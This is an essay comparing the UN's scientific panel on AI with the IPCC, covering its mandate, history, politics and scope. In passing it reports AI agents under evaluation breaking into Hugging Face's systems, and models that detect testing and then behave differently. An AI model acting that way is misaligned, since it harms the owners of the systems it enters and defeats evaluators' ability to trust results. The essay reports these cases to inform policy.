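# A recurring UN assessment of AI risks and impacts on the IPCC model: design, scope and frequency

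## Scientific assessments, the IPCC and the UN's AI panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) to report every year on what research shows about the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence. Its 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026 and are due to publish the first comprehensive one in 2027. Such a body is usually called "an IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that has assessed climate science since 1988. The two bodies differ in who their members are, how often they report and what governments may do to the text. How much of the IPCC's experience applies to AI depends largely on those differences.

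### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research that experts write to inform decisions. The experts judge how strong the published evidence is and explain what it supports and where specialists still disagree, without running experiments or collecting data of their own. The IPCC (2024) says its author teams assess published literature, use defined language to state how certain they are of each finding, and distinguish well-established knowledge from evolving understanding and from questions on which several views exist.

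*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) divides the path from research to policy into generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. The AI field generates plenty of evidence but does much less to synthesise it or form a consensus. NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet Bommasani judges the evidence on basic questions, such as what people use AI models for, to be very thin. An assessment can sort through the existing papers, but it can only report that data on use are missing, not supply them, so its quality depends on what researchers have studied.

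Bommasani distinguishes synthesis from consensus. The International AI Safety Report is a separate expert report on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and 96 experts worked on the edition that appeared in early 2025. Bommasani rates it the best synthesis available and wants it to remain a synthesis. Its writers can record existing agreement, but they are too busy producing the report to run a process that builds agreement. IPCC authors have such a process. Their working groups meet repeatedly to argue points out, and they record any remaining disagreement in the text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* describes the panel's mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement. At least as written, that mandate is closer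 to the safety report's role than to the IPCC's.

Unlike an assessment, an advisory report recommends a course of action. IPCC authors may project the climate under several scenarios and discuss the implications of each response option, but they do not tell governments which option to take. The standard phrase for this is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". An AI assessment could likewise report how often a given safeguard failed in published tests, while an advisory report could recommend that governments make the safeguard compulsory. Even in climate science, this separation seems to have taken some time to become established. The UN's founding request of 1988, as Bommasani quotes it, was for a "comprehensive review and recommendations", including elements for a possible climate convention. The principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted a decade later, and has amended several times since,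 require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy".

Unlike a scientific assessment, an inspection establishes facts about one site or company, normally to check them against a rule, and requires a right of access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) assigns the two jobs to separate organisations. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks. The other organisation would set standards and possibly monitor compliance, through methods ranging from self-reporting by states to inspections of large data centres, partly modelled on nuclear safeguards. The UN has built only the first kind of organisation. *AI explained*, a guide from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), calls the Panel's role "scientific rather than regulatory", and the General Assembly gave the Panel no power to enter a company's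 premises or demand its records. Its members therefore depend on what developers and outside researchers publish or are willing to tell them.

### The IPCC in outline

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and the General Assembly endorsed it that year. Its members are 195 governments, not scientists. Their representatives meet in plenary session at least once a year and decide by consensus on the budget, the work programme, and the scope and outline of each report. They also elect the Chair and the Bureau, a committee that guides the scientific and technical work. Participation is voluntary. When the US government announced its withdrawal in January 2026, the IPCC replied that participation remains open to every member country of the UN or the WMO.

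Volunteer scientists write the IPCC's reports. Coordinating Lead Authors and Lead Authors are responsible for each chapter and bring in Contributing Authors for particular subjects. Chapter Scientists, most of them early in their careers, may check facts and compare findings across chapters. Thousands of other experts review the drafts, and Review Editors make sure the authors address the comments. According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 scientific papers.

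The IPCC divides its assessments among three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how societies can adapt, and Working Group III the ways of limiting it. A separate task force develops methods for counting national greenhouse gas emissions. Different authors assess what is happening and what governments could do about it, so a reader who doubts the economics of Working Group III can still rely on the physics of Working Group I.

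The IPCC's main product is the Assessment Report, which generally consists of a report from each of the three working groups and a Synthesis Report that draws them together. Special Reports cover a single issue, such as the one on climate change and cities planned for March 2027. Methodology Reports give countries guidelines for their emissions inventories. Governments review drafts and approve the short summary for policymakers line by line. Under the 1998 principles, a working group's conclusions become official IPCC views only once the plenary has accepted them.

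An IPCC assessment cycle, which runs from the scoping of one main report to its completion, takes years. The sixth cycle ended in March 2023 with its Synthesis Report, and the seventh began that July. The IPCC plans the seventh cycle's Synthesis Report for late 2029, but governments had still not agreed a timeline for the working group reports by 4 December 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

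### How the idea reached AI

Canada and France made the first serious attempt to copy the IPCC model. On 7 June 2018, just before that year's G7 summit, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced plans to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The mandate, which Trudeau's office published in December, described a "global point of reference for understanding and sharing research results", which sounds like the role of an assessment body. But the same sentence added best practices and the convening of international AI initiatives, and the plan had scientists, industry, civil society and governments working together in one organisation. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) still used the name International Panel in May 2019.

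Canada and France launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in 2020 with 13 other founding members. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* presents it as the outcome of two years' work on the 2018 statement. The Partnership had working groups and a centre of expertise in Montréal, and Ho and colleagues count its expert reports among the early efforts to build consensus on AI. But it had no counterpart to the IPCC's Assessment Report, and its membership was a small fraction of the UN's.

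Interest revived in 2023, after chatbots had drawn the attention of heads of government to AI. In July, Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, citing as precedents the IPCC, IPBES (which assesses biodiversity and ecosystem services) and the scientific panel that assesses ozone depletion. They were not especially confident that it would work. Research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce, so a commission might first have to encourage the research it was meant to review, by holding workshops and publishing research agendas. They also worried about political pressure, because states would nominate the experts and the field lacked a mature scientific discipline that could help them resist it. They concluded that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build consensus, and that smaller, less formal advisory panels might keep up with the technology better.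 Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN Panel, was a co-author.

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and others proposed an International Panel on AI Safety modelled on the IPCC. Its subject was narrower than the one the UN later chose. The Bletchley summit followed within weeks and launched the International AI Safety Report, so diplomats in New York already had a working example of a fast, expert-led assessment from outside the UN when they began negotiating the UN panel.

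Within the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. It published an interim report that December and a final one in September 2024. Both were advisory reports in the sense given above, and the final report recommended, among other things, an international scientific panel. Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, calls the present Panel the direct product of that recommendation. Later in September 2024, at the Summit of the Future, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to creating the Panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance.

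The Compact left the terms open, and settling them took eleven months. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the main dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The developing countries wanted governments to have light oversight of the Panel's administration and a larger say in nominating experts. Northern governments opposed any channel through which a state might influence the science. There was much wider agreement on keeping technology companies at a distance and the UN's own agencies out of the content.

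The outcome was the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. It provides for a Panel of 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with one Co-Chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They are to synthesise and analyse existing research in one annual summary report, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with thematic briefs (short reports on a single subject) as the Panel thinks necessary. Military uses of AI are outside the mandate. The Co-Chairs may update the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue, where governments, companies and civil society groups discuss policy. Oweke calls the resolution vague, and it is vague on working methods. The IPCC's plenary of governments writes the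 IPCC's rules of procedure, but resolution 79/325 does not specify how the Panel's rules are to be written.

### The Panel's first year

The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 for a three-year term ending on 11 February 2029. The United States, which has the leading AI companies, asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated. Usual allies of the United States, including the European Union, Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea, joined a statement welcoming the appointments.

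The Panel held its first meeting on 3 March, with Guterres attending in New York, and its members first gathered in person in Madrid in April. They released the preliminary report on 1 July. It covers seven domains, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Governments discussed it at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. No group of 40 people could carry out an IPCC-style review in four months. The members acknowledged this by calling the report preliminary and saying that they would update it progressively.

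The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief covers one incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The brief separates what the incident showed from what might follow with more capable agents. The Panel declined either to predict a severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as reassurance.

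This is still assessment, because it sets one incident against the wider research, but it resembles both inspection and recommendation. Readers could mistake a report on a named company's failure for the result of an inspection, which the Panel has no power to carry out. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member, also said in the same release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which is close to a recommendation. The IPCC seldom faces this problem so acutely, because its reports review a body of literature rather than recent news.

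A second brief, on how countries can build AI capacity, followed in November. The UN Innovation Network's page on it, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is dated 20 November. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported the brief two days later, on the eve of an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown. The Panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, by using existing systems or adapting openly available ones, provided they invest in data, skills and institutions. China had urged the Panel in February to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and developing countries had pressed for a fair part in AI governance. The Panel's 40 members have to serve a wide range of concerns, as the two briefs partly show.

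The Panel's next annual report is to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and is presumably the comprehensive report due that year. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. By then the Panel will have published one comprehensive report, or two if the decision comes late in the session.

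| | IPCC | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments, with volunteer scientists as authors | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Output | Assessment Reports, Special Reports and Methodology Reports | Annual summary report and thematic briefs |
| Interval | Main reports every 5 to 7 years | One report a year, with briefs as needed |
| Government role | Agree scope and budget, review drafts, approve summaries | Appoint members and hear updates, with no approval of the text |

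## The case for a UN assessment and the limits of the climate comparison

Proponents of a UN assessment of AI usually argue that governments disagree about AI partly because they start from different facts, and that a common assessment would give them the same facts. They add that only a body that includes every country could produce facts that every country accepts. The history of ozone and climate diplomacy supports some of this argument, but less than proponents tend to assume. The United States, which has most of the computing power behind advanced AI, rejects their conclusion outright.

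### What shared facts can settle

Ho and colleagues argued in 2023 that even experts disagreed widely about what advanced AI would bring, and that this disagreement might grow as AI's effects multiplied, making joint action harder. The Panel's preliminary report (United Nations, 2026) describes governments as making consequential decisions on conflicting evidence that does not always reflect local conditions. On employment, for example, the Panel cites one study in which employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and another in which Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A labour minister who had read only one of them could easily plan for effects that don't match conditions in their own country. The Panel takes the two together as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different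 institutions, which neither study could show alone.

But many disagreements about AI concern priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the consultations before the first Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A government that wants data centres and trained staff could accept every finding about loss of control and still spend its money on data centres. The sociologist Grundmann argues more generally, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, that national interests and sovereignty matter as much as claims to knowledge about a common good.

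Some evidence suggests that assessments create common ground. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion whose participants saw views of AI risk converging across international forums, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the Panel's report. Participants also said that the safety reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. These are the impressions of anonymous participants at one meeting, and two governments can share categories without sharing a policy. If they are right, they support the claim that assessments create common ground, but they also count against the case for having the UN produce them, because the International AI Safety Report gained its influence without being a UN product.

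One reason for a universal body, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), is that scientific rigour alone does not win political acceptance. Governments also want to see their own perspectives in the result. Only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part in the first International AI Safety Report, and the UK government alone set its procedures. Ireland's representative dissented from the report's tone, calling it "excessively negative". The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. A UN assessment may be the only one in which those countries have any say.

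Pouget and colleagues, though, expected the UN's legitimacy to come from scientists and governments writing the report together, roughly as in the IPCC. They warned that a purely scientist-led process under the UN could dilute the content on risk and still miss the political benefit of involving every state. The General Assembly chose something close to that process. Governments do not approve the Panel's text, so they can disown its findings more easily than an IPCC summary that their own delegates have agreed to.

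### What happened with ozone and climate

Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition for progress" on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but accept that it does not guarantee cooperation. People who make this case often cite the ozone layer. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, two discoveries spurred governments to act. Molina and Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) can break down ozone, and in 1985 three British scientists confirmed a hole in the ozone layer above the Antarctic. Governments agreed the Vienna Convention that year and, in 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production. A chronology by the US agency NOAA lists international scientific assessments in 1981 and 1985, so negotiators had shared science available to them.

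That science had not settled the main question. In 1985 researchers had made two disturbing claims, one of extreme seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica and the other of large losses worldwide. According to the history *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, both claims were initially resolved in the year after governments adopted the Protocol. Benedick (2005), formerly the chief US negotiator, told the US Senate that the Protocol imposed real costs to prevent "speculative future dangers" based on theories rather than proven facts. He recalled elsewhere that few observers believed during the talks that governments could agree on strong controls.

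The influence of the assessments is easier to trace after 1987, when governments had a treaty with numerical limits that they could revise in response to new findings. New assessments appeared in 1989 and 1991, and governments amended the Protocol in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992. Benedick credits the accumulating evidence with major revisions that extended the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90 and brought forward their phase-out dates.

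The timing of the IPCC's early reports may make them look more influential than they were. The first came out in 1990, two years before governments adopted the UN climate convention, and the second in 1995, two years before the Kyoto Protocol. But the UN's founding request had already mentioned a possible convention, so governments were considering a treaty before the scientists reported. The agreed cuts were also much smaller than the science implied. Scientists working with the IPCC estimated that stabilising the climate at its present level would require cuts in carbon dioxide emissions of more than 60%. At Kyoto the industrialised countries accepted cuts averaging about 5%, after opponents of strict limits had used the remaining uncertainty to justify their reluctance.

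In *Ozone and climate governance*, Grundmann (2018) questions the assumptions that science drives policy and that policymakers need a single international assessment speaking with "one voice". Governments acted swiftly on ozone even though the science developed late, whereas efforts to control warming have failed so far despite many decades of research on carbon dioxide's effect on the climate. Part of the explanation is that some problems are "tame", with a recognisable solution, while others are "wicked", meaning that the parties dispute what the problem is and every remedy creates new conflicts. Protecting the ozone layer meant replacing a limited group of chemicals, whereas limiting climate change means altering how whole economies use energy.

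This seems right about climate but a little too strong about ozone, where the assessments did help governments to tighten the rules. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* complicates the comparison further with the political scientist Peter Haas's idea of an epistemic community, a group of experts who share values and policy goals as well as a view of the science. The atmospheric scientists of the 1980s were such a group, and their influence may have owed as much to their advocacy as to their assessments. A UN panel with a non-prescriptive mandate cannot copy that advocacy. The Panel also lacks a treaty like the one that made later ozone findings useful. It reports to the Global Dialogue, which has no controls to tighten and which, participants told Tanner and colleagues, currently has a mandate to meet only once more.

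### The evidence dilemma

The Panel describes a different problem with waiting for the facts, which it calls an "evidence dilemma." Policymakers need evidence to make sound decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make them. Governments that act early may regulate a harm that never occurs or choose a remedy that does not work, but if they wait, millions of people may already depend on the product, or the damage may be permanent.

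Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of measuring AI. The United Nations' preliminary report lists several obstacles. Leading models score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, so those tests no longer distinguish between them. A model may have memorised published answers during training. Some models can recognise when researchers are testing them, and may then perform differently than in ordinary use. Methods for testing agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, remain underdeveloped. The Panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to tests in realistic environments, techniques for examining the inside of a model, and monitoring after release. These would produce more evidence, but researchers outside the Panel would have to do the work.

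An assessment also adds delay, because its authors need time to read, argue and draft. A government with a strong technical institute may learn faster from the original research, but the Panel notes that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Without a slow review, those countries would probably have no review at all.

More importantly, an assessment could change how much evidence governments think they need before acting. The ozone negotiators acted on a theory because waiting for proof might have allowed too much damage. Ho and colleagues similarly argued that some of AI's challenges may require international action before the risks materialise. Without recommending a policy, the Panel can explain how strong the evidence for a risk is, how long better evidence would take to gather and whether the harm would be reversible.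 That is enough for a government to compare the consequences of acting wrongly with those of waiting.

At the report's launch, Guterres went further, telling governments not to wait and saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). The Panel was much more cautious in its list of gaps. Its members could not draw confident conclusions about AI's effect on economy-wide productivity or the labour market, or about how far it helps non-state groups to make biological weapons. They also found little evidence on whether existing governance instruments work. The evidence dilemma therefore applies to solutions as much as to risks, because a government fully convinced of a harm still has little basis for choosing a remedy.

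An assessment could also make the dilemma worse, because governments can always postpone a decision until the next report. Bommasani, who otherwise admires the IPCC, repeats the criticism that its search for consensus favours expected, quantified outcomes, where agreement is easiest, and may play down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, where waiting could do the most harm. If the Panel left a severe outcome out of its reports until its members agreed on the probability, it would reinforce the delay it warns about.

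### How AI differs from climate as a subject

The climate changes over decades, so most findings in a five-year-old IPCC report still hold, but AI changes within months. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI models, rose from 8% to 45% in the 16 months before the Panel's report. The Panel also cites a finding that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows roughly three- to eightfold between annual reports. The best reply to this objection is that some findings about AI last longer than others. A test score may be obsolete by publication. But the Panel also found that AI screening in health care works best where clinics can already treat the patients it identifies, and that finding could stay true for years. Annual reports and thematic briefs help keep up with what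 changes faster.

Data ownership is a harder problem. Public agencies run many of the satellites and weather stations behind the IPCC's evidence. In AI, private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025, according to the Panel, and developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems. Government experts mainly see the test results that companies choose to share. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could collect company data and remove sensitive details, but this would work only if companies agreed to take part or national laws required them to.

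Climate scientists also have well-tested physics and common measures, such as degrees of warming and tonnes of carbon dioxide. Ho and colleagues found no widely accepted account of how AI will develop, or even of the paths it could take. The closest thing AI has to a common measure is training compute, the number of calculations used to build a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared proposals to regulate models above a compute threshold and found suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do and a poorer guide to the harm it causes. There is also no common unit for harms as different as lost jobs, fake sexual images of children and attacks on power grids.

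The IPCC assesses the effects of climate change on health, cities and wildlife even though they have no common unit, so the lack of one need not prevent an assessment of AI. IPBES dealt with a similar difficulty by writing a conceptual framework that gave its many disciplines a shared vocabulary, and Ho and colleagues recommend a framework for AI too. Bommasani adds that people who disagree about the size of a risk can agree on how to measure it. Experts on openly released models, for example, broadly accept that the right question is how much risk a release adds to what people could already do. The lack of a theory is a more serious problem, because without one the Panel can describe present systems but has little basis for projecting what later systems will do.

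AI's effects also depend heavily on what developers decide. In research the Panel cites, extra training after a model's initial training made it up to 51% more persuasive, and a change in its instructions could add a further 27%. A measured effect may therefore apply to only one version of one product. The IPCC also faces unpredictable human choices, and it handles them with scenarios that give a range of warming for each emissions path. AI assessors could write conditional findings too, but the method suits climate better. Global emissions are the sum of countless decisions and shift slowly, whereas one company can add or remove a safeguard in an afternoon without telling assessors beforehand.

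Of the differences between AI and climate, strategic rivalry is the hardest for supporters of a UN assessment to answer. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and China has 15%. Both are building their own institutions. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and that 24 have joined Pax Silica, the US initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Climate negotiations also involved rivalries, but a mature scientific discipline helped the IPCC withstand political pressure, and AI research lacks one. The Panel has two American and two Chinese members, and its mandate avoids the most sensitive subject by excluding military uses. But the mandate still covers civilian models with military value, which are most of what the two countries are competing over.

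### Objections to the UN as host

The General Assembly's vote on the Panel's members on 12 February 2026 shows the limits of the claim to universal acceptance. Of the 193 member states, 117 voted in favour, four opposed the list or abstained, and 72 have no recorded vote. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the US representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

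In Newsday's fuller account of the US case, Lauren Lovelace, of the US mission, argued that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies and use them to promote "controlled surveillance societies". She also complained of "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel, and said the administration would work with like-minded nations instead. Later that month Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", as SpaceDaily reported. At a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's launch, the United States had already opposed every multilateral initiative on governing AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

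The Panel can only report, so the charge that the UN wants to regulate AI does not apply to it. The complaint about selection is stronger. Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, which shows the scale of the search but not why the 40 members were chosen. Some of the Panel's supporters raised related concerns. The UK urged the members to agree and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Ukraine objected that the Russian member had a possible conflict of interest through close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) repeated the developing countries' demand for transparent selection on merit.

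Supporters also want different things from the Panel. The European Union and the countries that joined its statement stressed scientific excellence and independence, while China and Iran stressed the needs of developing countries. In June, India's ambassador told the Co-Chairs that their work must stay "firmly anchored" in the mandate member states had agreed (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs*). To write a report that pleased all of these governments, the Panel might have to say very little.

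Tanner and colleagues note that, despite American opposition, a White House adviser spoke at the Geneva Dialogue in July about adoption and economic growth. But a US government that denies the UN's authority has little reason to help the Panel obtain data from American companies, which is probably the most serious practical consequence of the vote. The Panel can still serve the many governments that have no assessment of their own, but it cannot yet claim to supply facts that both leading AI powers accept.

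Pouget and colleagues also doubted that the UN could match the technical depth of a specialised body on advanced AI, because it would have to cover many other subjects and lacked a secretariat as expert as the UK's AI institute. The alternative hosts have problems too. The network of national AI safety institutes represents a small group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD has long experience of annual technical reports but is unlikely to admit China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, has a wide membership but often depends on funding for single projects. Pouget and colleagues preferred two parallel reports, one from the UN and one from elsewhere. If only one were possible, they thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

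### A scientific conference instead

Bommasani proposes that researchers form a consensus through the NeurIPS conference. Bommasani argues that consensus needs a process open to scientists and free from outside pressure, and that NeurIPS has the attendance and reputation to run one. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and its online reviewing system could bring in others. The international AI summits, by contrast, change with the political climate. At the 2023 summit the US vice president spoke of addressing the full range of AI's risks, but at the 2025 summit her successor said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

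The proposal starts with cheap trials. A standing working group would meet through the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track would invite surveys of expert opinion and analyses of conflicting evidence. Organisers would hold debates on disputed subjects and poll researchers before and after. Bommasani suggests starting with two subjects. The first is which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to rely on. EU law already requires developers to use methods "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed on what those are. The second is how to set the thresholds that determine which models a law covers.

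Bommasani expects some in the field to object that policy is outside the scope of NeurIPS and that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani responds to the first objection that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and has widened its scope many times, and to the second that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only after years of effort. Both replies are reasonable, especially for narrow technical questions.

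A bigger difficulty is that NeurIPS depends extensively on funding from the AI industry, which also supplies many of its attendees and some of its leaders. Bommasani acknowledges this and proposes to manage it much as the conference manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But those rules, which keep individual reviewers from judging colleagues' papers, do little about an institution's dependence on its sponsors. That dependence would give governments that distrust AI companies a ready reason to dismiss the result. A machine-learning conference is also poorly suited to determining how AI affects wages, elections or children, which takes economists, political scientists and psychologists.

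Bommasani wrote the proposal before the Panel existed and did not compare the two in detail, but they could work together. If NeurIPS researchers agreed on which tests to trust, the Panel could use that agreement in its reports instead of having its 40 members settle the question. Governments would still need someone to consider those results alongside the evidence on jobs, rights and development, which no conference has offered to do.

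## The standing remit: which risks and impacts to cover

An assessment that considers jobs, rights and development together needs a remit that covers all three. The remit stays in force from one report to the next, while the questions for each report can change. Its drafters must decide whether to include AI's benefits as well as its risks, whether to cover all AI or only the most advanced systems, whether to let the assessors do original research, and whether to include military uses. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly included benefits, left "artificial intelligence" undefined, limited the Panel to existing research and excluded military uses.

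### How the mandate narrowed

Costa Rica and Spain, which led the negotiations, first outlined a more active body than the one the UN created. They issued the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) on 28 February, after consulting governments and other groups. They proposed that the Panel assess AI's opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks. It would also search systematically for developments that may matter later, known as horizon scanning, and give early warnings about fast-changing technologies. It could also "initiate targeted research on capacity-building gaps", so its members could have started a study of what a country lacked in order to use AI if nobody had done one.

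The zero draft, the first full text for governments to negotiate, followed on 19 March. It dropped horizon scanning, early warnings and targeted research but kept capabilities in the remit. It also gave the Panel the task of identifying "model biases" and gaps in countries' capacity. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary from a project that followed the talks, describes a 20-member expert committee with the power to define research areas.

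The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents business, wanted a narrower task. It asked for a clear statement that the Panel "does not conduct new research" and only distils what others have found. It suggested that the Panel collate material from bodies such as the OECD and the national AI safety institutes, to avoid duplicating their work. It also asked what "model biases" meant, and proposed replacing the phrase with a vaguer one about "other challenges and proposed solutions".

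By 15 May, the panel's task was to synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), which appeared on 4 June, omits capabilities, capacity gaps and model biases. It also added a requirement that the annual report be non-prescriptive, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The ICC got much of what it had asked for, although governments may have had their own reasons for the changes.

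Removing subjects from the list made little practical difference, because "opportunities, risks and impacts" is broad enough to cover almost anything. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) devotes the first of its seven domains to AI science and its advances. It describes the panel's mandate as covering "the state, risks and capabilities of AI", which is closer to the zero draft than to the resolution. It also covers bias and gaps in countries' capacity, and brings back horizon scanning as a list of short-, medium- and long-term trajectories that ends with self-improving agents.

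Losing the power to start research mattered more. The Panel found that evidence on AI's economic effects comes mainly from advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and warned that policies based on it may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. Under the February outline, the members could have started studies in those places, at least on what countries need in order to use AI, but now they can only point out that the studies are missing.

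The restriction makes sense, because assessors who ran their own studies would later have to judge them. But the line between synthesis and research is unclear. The members say they have inventoried the instruments for governing AI at the corporate, national and international levels, which goes some way beyond summarising papers. An inventory of existing rules seems to fall within a mandate to "analyse", though a survey of workers in Nairobi would not.

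### Benefits, risks and kinds of AI

The case for including benefits is partly political. Pouget and colleagues argued that a report confined to the risks of advanced AI would frustrate governments that worry more about missing out on the technology. These include many low-income countries, as well as China and France, which want to build up their own AI industries. Covering benefits would win those governments' interest, but it would slow the work and create more points of disagreement. Countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States might also complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

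The UN has a precedent for leaving benefits out. Its scientific committee on atomic radiation studies exposure and its effects, but explicitly excludes the economic benefits of nuclear technology and safety standards. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this approach would work for AI. Radiation science is relatively stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee, whereas AI changes quickly and affects every country's economy.

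Covering both risks and benefits also makes scientific sense, because the same product can help and harm the same people. The Panel describes a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Compared with students who had no AI, those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice, and those who used a tutoring version that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later test, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutoring version reduced this harm. An assessment limited to risks would have reported the weaker learning but not the design that mostly avoided it, and one limited to benefits might have reported only the 48% improvement in practice.

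Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, pose a similar problem. The Panel notes that they let a country keep sensitive data at home and that the producer cannot later withdraw access. For the same reason, the producer can do almost nothing to stop misuse after release. A health ministry deciding whether to build on such a model needs information on both the benefits and the misuse risk from the same source.

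The resolution does not mention the choice between covering only advanced systems and covering all AI. The International AI Safety Report had explicitly been limited to advanced systems. Pouget and colleagues describe its 2024 interim edition as covering the capabilities of these systems, methods for evaluating them and reducing their risks, and categories of risk such as malicious use and effects on whole social systems. They point out that this left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which were already affecting societies on a large scale.

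The Panel has no such limit, but it has partly adopted one by making general-purpose AI, rather than task-specific AI built for one job in one field, "the main topic" of its preliminary report. It does cover some of what the safety report omitted, including how algorithms designed to hold users' attention amplify polarising content and how AI surveillance lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations.

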